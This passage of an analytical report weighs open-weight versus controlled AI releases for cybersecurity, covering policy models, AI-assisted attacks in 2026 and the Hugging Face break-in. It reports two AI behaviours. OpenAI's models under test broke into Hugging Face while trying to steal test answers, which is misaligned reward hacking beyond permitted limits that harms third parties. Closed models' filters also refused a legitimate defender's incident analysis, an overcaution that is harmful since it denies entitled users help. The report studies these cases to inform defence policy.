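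### How the best policy depends on the assumptions

Commey scores each policy by its benefits minus its harms, with later years counting for less. In the baseline, a defender-first window of 1.72 years scores slightly higher than safeguarded open weights. Commey then repeats the comparison with 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and again with wider ranges for each assumption.

| Policy | Baseline score (higher is better) | Share of combinations where it is best | Share with wider ranges |
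|---|---|---|---|
| Defender-first access | −1.07 | 31% | 24% |
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.11 | 44% | 33% |
| Controlled access | −1.46 | 18% | 32% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.96 | 7% | 11% |

These shares count combinations that Commey chose to include, so they are not probabilities. When he includes more extreme combinations, controlled access does almost as well as safeguarded release. The 1.72-year window isn't a recommendation, because he capped it at two years and the best length came out close to that cap.

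The ranking depends heavily on how much opportunistic misuse is assumed. Controlled access is best in 2.5 per cent of cases when opportunistic misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38 per cent when it is in the highest. Adversaries' substitution speed has less effect, with controlled access's share falling from 25 per cent in the slowest quarter to 13 per cent in the fastest. In this model, the number of casual attackers and the harm they do therefore matter more than whether serious attackers will get the capability anyway, which is often the focus of arguments about open models.

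The everyday benefits of open models matter about as much. The baseline sets the yearly benefit of open release at four to five times that of controlled access, for reasons such as privacy and competition. Commey varies the size of this advantage but never tests a case where controlled access has the larger benefit. A reader who thinks a well-run hosted service is nearly as useful as a download should therefore discount the results that favor open weights.

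Safeguarded release does well partly because Commey assumes in the baseline that safeguards deter 62 per cent of opportunistic misuse, even though experts can remove them. This could be too optimistic, because once one expert has removed them and uploaded the altered copy, casual attackers only have to find it.

### When both sides search for flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe leave out who gets access. Their result, that better tools for both sides help attackers at first and defenders later, comes from a simple formula. Suppose a program has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them, and the defender finds and fixes D. If each side's finds are random and independent, the attacker can expect to have

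A × (N − D)/N

flaws that it can still use.

The formula also gives the offence-defence balance. To expect one usable flaw, the attacker has to find N/(N − D) flaws. The table compares this with the defender's effort when there are 10 flaws, all equally hard to find.

| Flaws the defender finds | Flaws the attacker must find to expect one it can use | Attacker's effort for each unit of defender's effort |
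|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 5 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 10 | 1.1 |
| 10 | Impossible | Impossible |

Attack is relatively cheapest in the middle, when the defender has found about half the flaws.

Invasions follow the same pattern in a second model. A border has ten crossing points, each with room for one unit of attacking troops, and each defending unit can stop two attacking units. If both armies have two units, the defender has to spread them across the border, with 0.2 at each crossing. The attacker fills two crossings and gets 1.2 units through. If both armies have five units, the defender has 0.5 at every crossing and nobody gets through.

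Defence wins in the end in both models because a defender who fully covers a point can stop almost any attack there, and can eventually cover every point. This may not hold for guns, since raiders can still surprise an armed family. Garfinkel and Dafoe give missile defence as a counter-example. If each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of stopping its missile, then on average two missiles get through when both sides fire 10, and 20 get through when both fire 100. The defender can't fire enough interceptors to close every gap, partly because they would get in each other's way.

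They suggest later work on attacks that use pathogens or trick people, so their result for software flaws doesn't show that defenders eventually win against biological weapons or fraud.

Open access to AI could help defenders, because attackers and defenders who search with the same model may find mostly the same flaws, and a flaw the defender has fixed is useless to the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite earlier research suggesting that attackers rarely rediscovered the flaws defenders found, but people using varied methods did most of that searching, so that finding may not hold for AI.

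### Repair as the limit

The flaw-finding model leaves out new flaws and missed repairs. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points out that the favourable result requires companies to spend money on defence. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) assumes that new flaws keep appearing and that an organisation can repair only a limited number, and concludes that finding flaws faster is not enough. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) allows the number of attackers working on an unpatched flaw to grow over time, and finds that the expected number of successful attacks stays finite only if attackers' activity grows more slowly than both discovery and patching.

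*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) describes deterrence without retaliation. An attacker stops searching once the defender's discovery rate multiplied by its repair rate passes a threshold. The threshold rises with the value of the target and the productivity of the attacker's search, and falls as the attacker's search costs rise. If the product of the defender's two rates is a quarter of the threshold, the attacker wins the race half the time. Doubling both rates would then bring the defender to the threshold.

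Under this formula, if equal access to a new model doubles the speed at which both sides find flaws but leaves repair unchanged, the attacker's chance of winning stays the same. If it doubles the speed of repair too, the chance falls. To lower that chance, an open model therefore needs to help with testing and installing patches as well as with finding flaws.

### A game of staged release

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this race week by week. The AI developer chooses how long to hold a new model back from attackers. An attacker has to find a flaw and build a way to exploit it, or work backwards from a published patch. A defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait for users to install it.

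Adding up the average time for each step shows how release affects the race. The table uses their estimated success rates for Claude Opus 4.6 (the older model) and Claude Mythos Preview (the newer one). It covers a single flaw and leaves out attacks based on the patch.

| Who has the newer model | Attacker ready | Defender ships the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
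| Only the defender | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving both sides the newer model speeds up both but increases the attacker's lead from 1.5 to 3.1 weeks. Giving it only to the defender puts the defender ahead. In the full game, attacks become about a quarter more frequent when both sides move from GPT-4o, a much older model, to Mythos, but defenders' total losses hardly change. For the release of Mythos, Landolt and colleagues calculate a best window of 24 weeks with two flaws and 12 weeks with one.

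This game's assumptions nearly guarantee that a head start helps. Attackers can't get the newer capability anywhere else during the window, and the selected defenders never leak it. The only downside of a longer window is therefore the penalty that Landolt and colleagues assume for delay. Commey's model is more realistic here, because adversaries can find substitutes while defenders are still working.

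The finding that equal upgrades barely help defenders is more informative, but it depends on rough estimates. At the rates assumed for GPT-4o, the defender would ship a patch in about 35 weeks and the attacker would need 39, so the defender can finish first despite having more steps to complete. The attacker gets ahead with newer models because their estimated gains are especially large in building exploits.

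### Measurements and guesses

Few of the numbers in these models come from measurement.

| Quantity | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|
| How far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking | Tests of the models |
| How fast users install patches | Industry data, about 63 days on average for software |
| How well a model does each step of attack or repair | Estimates from test scores by GPT-5.1, playing five security experts |
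| How soon each group finds a substitute | Commey's assumption |
| How fast defenders turn access into protection | Commey's assumption; Glasswing gives partial evidence |
| Harm from opportunistic attackers | Commey's assumption |
| Share of casual misuse that safeguards deter | Commey's assumption |
| Cost of delaying a release | Assumed in both models |

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, estimates that open-weight models lag by four to seven months. The wait for a usable substitute can be longer, because a group also needs the hardware and skill to run the model. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, recommends at least 64 specialised processors for its open-weight Kimi K3, which a small hospital is unlikely to have.

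The lag also points to a weakness in Commey's model, which assumes that each group searches for a substitute independently. When a company publishes the weights of a comparable AI model, all three groups can download it on the same day. Opportunistic attackers' λ is then no longer near zero, and keeping one company's AI model closed delays everyone only until another company releases a similar one. That makes restriction by a single company less valuable, but also less harmful to defenders, who don't have to wait long either.

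Better records could replace some of the guesses. Commey recommends tracking how long defenders take to turn access into working protection and how often hosted models refuse legitimate security work. Without these records, he notes, nobody can tell whether privileged access gave defenders a head start or never protected anyone.

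## The record so far of attackers and defenders using AI

Most of the evidence on how attackers and defenders use AI comes from hacking. In the summer of 2026, that evidence looked fairly good for defenders. In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, while nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. By early December, British and American agencies were warning of more AI-assisted attacks, and reported data breaches in Japan had risen sharply.

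### The rise in attacks

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that NCSC officials linked the attackers' speed and persistence to hacking frameworks, programs that steer an AI model through an attack. Attackers combine these frameworks with cheap open models, or with access to other models bought from illegal resellers. Security teams originally used such frameworks to test their own defences, so both sides can get them.

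Attackers are mostly using AI to exploit old weaknesses faster. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that the NCSC said none of the weaknesses were new and the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. But AI agents search exhaustively, cost little to run and reduce the skill an attacker needs. An analyst at the security company CrowdStrike described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which an agent given only rudimentary instructions found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

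American agencies have given similar warnings without figures. The FBI warned in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), published on 5 December, that attackers had used AI against organisations worldwide, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that a Trump administration order tells agencies to call AI "super intelligence", and reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

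Companies in Japan must report a breach of personal data to the privacy regulator within three to five days of discovering it. The table uses the regulator's preliminary figures, as reported in Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026).

| Period | Breach reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| April to September 2026 | 1,264 | 6.9 |
| 1 to 16 October 2026 | 830 | 52 |

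The daily rate of breaches in early October was about fifteen times the previous fiscal year's. About 70 per cent of the October breaches affected fewer than 100,000 people each, but four affected more than 10 million. Nippon.com attributes many of the breaches to attackers with AI tools but gives no number.

### More attacks or better detection

A higher count can also mean that defenders notice more of the attacks. According to the NCSC, attacks by AI agents are noisy and easy to detect, so they are more likely to be counted than a careful human's. Suppose defenders notice 20 per cent of 1,000 attacks by people, and count 200. If agents carry out half of those attacks instead, and defenders notice 60 per cent of the agents' attacks, the count doubles to 400 although the number of attacks is the same.

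Publicity could have a similar effect. In November the FBI told organisations how to recognise one common framework, so some victims may now report attacks as AI-assisted that they would earlier have recorded as ordinary. The NCSC has not published a figure for its "marked rise", so it is hard to judge how much of the rise comes from better detection.

Japan's figures are less open to this objection because they include only breaches that exposed personal data, not failed attempts. Companies may now discover breaches faster, but that is unlikely to explain a fifteenfold rise.

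A bigger problem is that one attack can lead to many reports. On 13 November, attackers broke into a service run by the Japanese company Plaid, causing breaches at about 2,200 companies, according to Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If each company filed a report, there would be more reports from this attack than the regulator received from April to mid-October. The attack came too late to affect the figures in the table, but smaller attacks of the same kind may have inflated them.

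In a separate survey, MM Research Institute, a Japanese research company, counted 237 breaches in all of November, far fewer than the regulator's 830 in half of October. The two probably count different things, but the survey also shows a rise. Providers of business cloud services had fewer than ten breaches a month until the summer and 52 in November. Attacks in Japan therefore almost certainly increased, though probably less than fifteenfold.

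### What share involved open models

No agency has published the share of attacks that used open-weight models, and there is too little evidence for a reasonable estimate. The NCSC mentions open models and resold access together. The FBI gives no count of incidents. News On Japan's *Cyberattacks Hit Japanese Police and Businesses* reports concern that hackers may have used Chinese-developed AI, which could well mean open models. CrowdStrike's analyst said that older open models such as DeepSeek's work well enough for many attackers, partly because their safeguards are easy to overcome.

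The known cases could also be a misleading sample. Developers can search their records for misuse of closed models but not of downloaded ones, so investigators may find it easier to prove that an attacker used a closed model.

Even an exact share of attacks that used open models would not show how much of the harm would have happened anyway. Gun traces have the same limit. Suppose 60 of 100 attacks used open models, but 45 of those 60 attackers would otherwise have bought resold access to a closed model. Only 15 attacks would have depended on open weights. The NCSC's mention of resellers is evidence that some attackers have substitutes, as Commey assumes.

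The hacking frameworks may matter as much as the models. Artex, a free tool for testing an organisation's defences, came out in July 2026, and attackers were misusing it by August. It disappeared from GitHub, the code-sharing site, on 8 October. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) summarises a count from The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) of 8,427 Artex control panels visible on the internet between June and late November. Of these, 7,596 first appeared after the tool's removal. Some belonged to researchers and security testers, and the number might have grown faster without the removal. Still, the removal clearly did not take Artex out of circulation, just as governments have mostly failed to recover guns they let into circulation.

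The arrival of Artex could also explain the timing of the rise. If old weaknesses and older models are enough for many attacks, a convenient framework could have caused the rise without any new model. Another possible cause is newer open models, which would have been reaching the hacking ability of the spring's best closed models at about that time.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The best-documented case of an open model helping a defender began on a weekend in July 2026, when a system of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which runs a large platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion. Staff then had to work out from a log of more than 17,000 events what the agents had done, including which credentials they had reached and which activity was a decoy.

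The staff first sent this material to leading closed models through commercial services. The developers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters could not tell a defender from an attacker. So the staff ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own computers. This kept all credentials inside the company, and the staff finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

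The case for open models is strongest in this situation, because the suppliers of the closed models refused to serve a legitimate defender during an emergency. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, calls the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. Hugging Face was more cautious. It recommended that defenders have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident, but added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Developers could also solve the problem by approving known security teams in advance, though a small company attacked for the first time might not be on the list.

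The open model GLM-5.2 did not prevent the break-in, but Hugging Face credits it with the forensic analysis afterward. Zuckerberg's essay describes a different use for open models, helping to patch flaws. Hugging Face also changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week. That suggests slow human response was also a weakness, which another model would not have fixed.

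Five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI said that its own models had broken in while it was testing their hacking ability with some safeguards off. The models were trying to steal the answers to the test. One of them was more capable than anything OpenAI had released, so open access to every public model would not have given Hugging Face an equally capable one. Hugging Face's staff still managed to investigate the attack with a weaker model, since an investigator has to be good enough at interpreting the evidence left behind but doesn't need to match the attacker's skill at breaking in.

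Few organisations could have done the same. Hugging Face employs AI specialists and owns or rents the hardware to run large models, while a small clinic may have neither. The attack happened by accident during a test, so it is weak evidence of how often criminals attack defenders whose suppliers have refused to help them.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

AI has made finding flaws much easier than fixing them, as volunteer maintainers learned from Anthropic's programme of restricted access to Claude Mythos. Large software companies may have done better. The record number of patches over the summer suggests they used the months before the attacks rose to fix flaws, although nobody has published how many of those patches came from AI.

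Publishing a patch can increase the danger for people who haven't installed it. In a report listed in its *Open-weight models*, the research organisation Epoch AI found that GLM 5.3, a later version of the model Hugging Face used, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. It did this for six releases, at a cost of about 1,000 dollars each. The same family of open models has therefore helped defenders investigate an attack and shown how attackers could exploit delays in updating. Which side benefits more depends largely on how quickly fixes reach users.

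Faster patching also carries a risk, because each patch changes a working system and can break it. If an organisation installs 400 patches a month and one in 200 causes a failure, it will have about two failures a month. If AI helps to triple the number of patches, it will have about six, even though each patch is as reliable as before.

In the United States in November, outages disrupted Microsoft's platforms and the systems of several federal agencies. According to Skinner, officials attributed most of the disruption to technical problems, although the Department of Agriculture also reported a security incident. Johnson reports that widespread patching of flaws found with AI appears to have been part of the cause. If so, some of the harm from AI-assisted hacking comes from efforts to prevent it, and a count of attacks would miss that harm.

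### Why some organisations patch slowly

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that attackers can automate their work more freely than defenders can. An AI agent can learn from clear feedback when it attacks, because an attack either works or it doesn't, and a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. Defence often has no clear sign of success, and defenders have to make changes to live systems, where a bad firewall rule can stop a business as completely as an attack. Someone therefore has to approve each risky change and take responsibility for it, even if an AI can propose changes quickly.

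Testing and installing patches is hardest for organisations with few staff. Suppose a town council needs 60 patches a month and its two technicians can test and install 50, so its backlog grows by 10 a month. If AI doubles the number of flaws that researchers find, the council needs 120 patches a month and the backlog grows by 70. After six months, 420 patches are waiting instead of 60. An AI that picked out the five most important patches, or safely tested patches on a copy of the council's systems, would help the technicians more than one that found still more flaws.

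Old equipment makes the problem worse, because replacing a machine that no longer gets patches costs far more than updating one that does. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed to AI that uncovers longstanding weaknesses. Experts cited by News On Japan say that slow decision-making in Japanese organisations lets the damage spread. Giving such organisations a better model does not replace their old machines or make their managers decide faster.

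A government can do some of the defensive work itself. The NCSC is developing a system called Cyber Shield, in which AI agents would find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. This is closer to having a police force than to arming every household. Chismon says such autonomous defence isn't ready to be relied on. He advises organisations to begin with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise threat reports, and to keep improving their conventional security.

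Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, compares the next few years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but clears the brush that feeds such fires. This resembles Garfinkel and Dafoe's result that more searching helps attackers first and defenders later. The NCSC thinks good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen, which suggests that most of the damage is avoidable. But the brush can grow back if companies keep writing flawed software. The organisations that patch slowest would also suffer most of the damage, so clinics and councils might still be paying for it after large technology companies have become more secure.

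### How far open models trail closed ones

The lag between closed and open models limits how long defenders can use a model better than any that attackers can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by finding, for each open model, the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score on a general index. On 3 December, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Another closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier.

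The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model, then drops. It was only 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November. That lower number matters more to defenders because it measures how soon attackers could download a model as good as one defenders could already rent.

Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks the models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a human. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks, some with public questions and some with private ones.

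| Measure | Lag of open models |
|---|---|
| Raschka, best open model on 3 December | 93 days |
| Raschka, best American open model on 3 December | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla, length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
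| UK AI Security Institute, hacking | 4 to 7 months |

The longer lag on private benchmarks may mean that developers of open models tune them more heavily to public tests. If so, public scores understate how far open models trail the best closed models in practice.

It isn't clear that the gap is closing. The open models Raschka lists were 64 to 175 days behind at release, with no steady trend. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks open models can do doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But Mozilla also finds that the gap resets with each round of releases, and it campaigns for open software, so there is some reason to doubt this projection.

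A model that lags by a few months can be much worse at hacking. Willison describes a test, published in May 2026, in which models tried to build working attacks from 898 real flaws. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and GPT-5.5 on 120, while the slightly older GPT-5.4 succeeded on 54. The remaining models each succeeded on fewer than 15.

The lag helps defenders only if they can finish their repairs before it ends. In Anthropic's programme, a completed patch took about two weeks on average, and users take about 63 days to install one, for a total of about 77 days, not counting the time to find the flaw. A lag of 64 days is too short, while one of four to seven months is long enough for an average organisation but perhaps not for a slow one. Partners who get a closed model before the public have longer, provided that they use it in time to meet the condition for defender-first access.

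### Removing attack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Developers of open models can also limit what attackers gain by leaving some material out of the training data. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks before training the model. This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, still well above its predecessor's 33 per cent.

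The removal made the model fail about twice as often as it would have otherwise (19 per cent of the time instead of 9.5), but it reversed only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. Much of a model's hacking ability probably comes from its general programming skill, which Moonshot did not want to remove. Attackers who download Kimi K3.1 Pro therefore still get a far better hacking tool than the previous version.

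Leaving material out of a model's training data is harder to undo than training the model to refuse. An expert can remove a refusal and share the altered copy, but restoring missing knowledge requires collecting suitable material and training the model further. That extra work should stop more opportunistic attackers than sophisticated ones, which would matter a great deal in Commey's model. But defenders need to understand attacks too. If Moonshot had removed enough to make its model useless for hacking, the model might also have been useless for the kind of analysis Hugging Face needed in July.

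Small organisations are unlikely to run the model themselves in any case. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as "3T-class", meaning it has about three trillion parameters, so most small defenders would have to rent it from a hosting company. They could choose between several hosts, so no single supplier could cut them off, but they would still depend on someone else's computers.

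Kimi K3.1 Pro can't have started the rise in attacks. Its weights came out on 4 November, two months after the NCSC began to see more AI-assisted attacks and more than two weeks after the Japanese regulator's figures end. Any effect it has on attackers or defenders will appear in later data.

### The wider judgement and biological risk

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, left open whether AI would help attackers or defenders more in cybersecurity. British officials have since come to expect that it will help attackers more, at least in the short term. Chismon expects AI-enabled attacks to grow while automated defence matures. In December, the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that progress in the most advanced models changes the risk for every organisation. The evidence from late 2026 supports this short-term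 view, but a few months of rising attacks can't show who will have the advantage once organisations have fixed their old flaws.

The evidence on biological weapons comes mostly from tests of models. According to the international report, several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop such weapons. How much that help would matter is uncertain, since an attacker also needs materials and laboratory skill.

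A year without a biological attack would be weak evidence about this risk, because such attacks are so rare. Suppose a serious attack normally happens once in ten years, and AI doubles the rate. The chance of a year without any attack would fall only from about 90 to 82 per cent. Japan's breach reports showed a change within months because attackers break into companies every day. A similar increase in the risk of biological attacks could go unnoticed for many years, or become known only through a disaster.

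Removing dangerous material from training data may therefore make more sense for biology than for hacking. Many organisations need a model that can recognise an attack on their computers, while very few need one that can explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous. The removal would mainly hamper researchers who develop vaccines and treatments, some of whom need closely related knowledge. Developers could give those researchers a separate model with controlled access, which is easier to arrange for a few hundred laboratories than for every company with a website.
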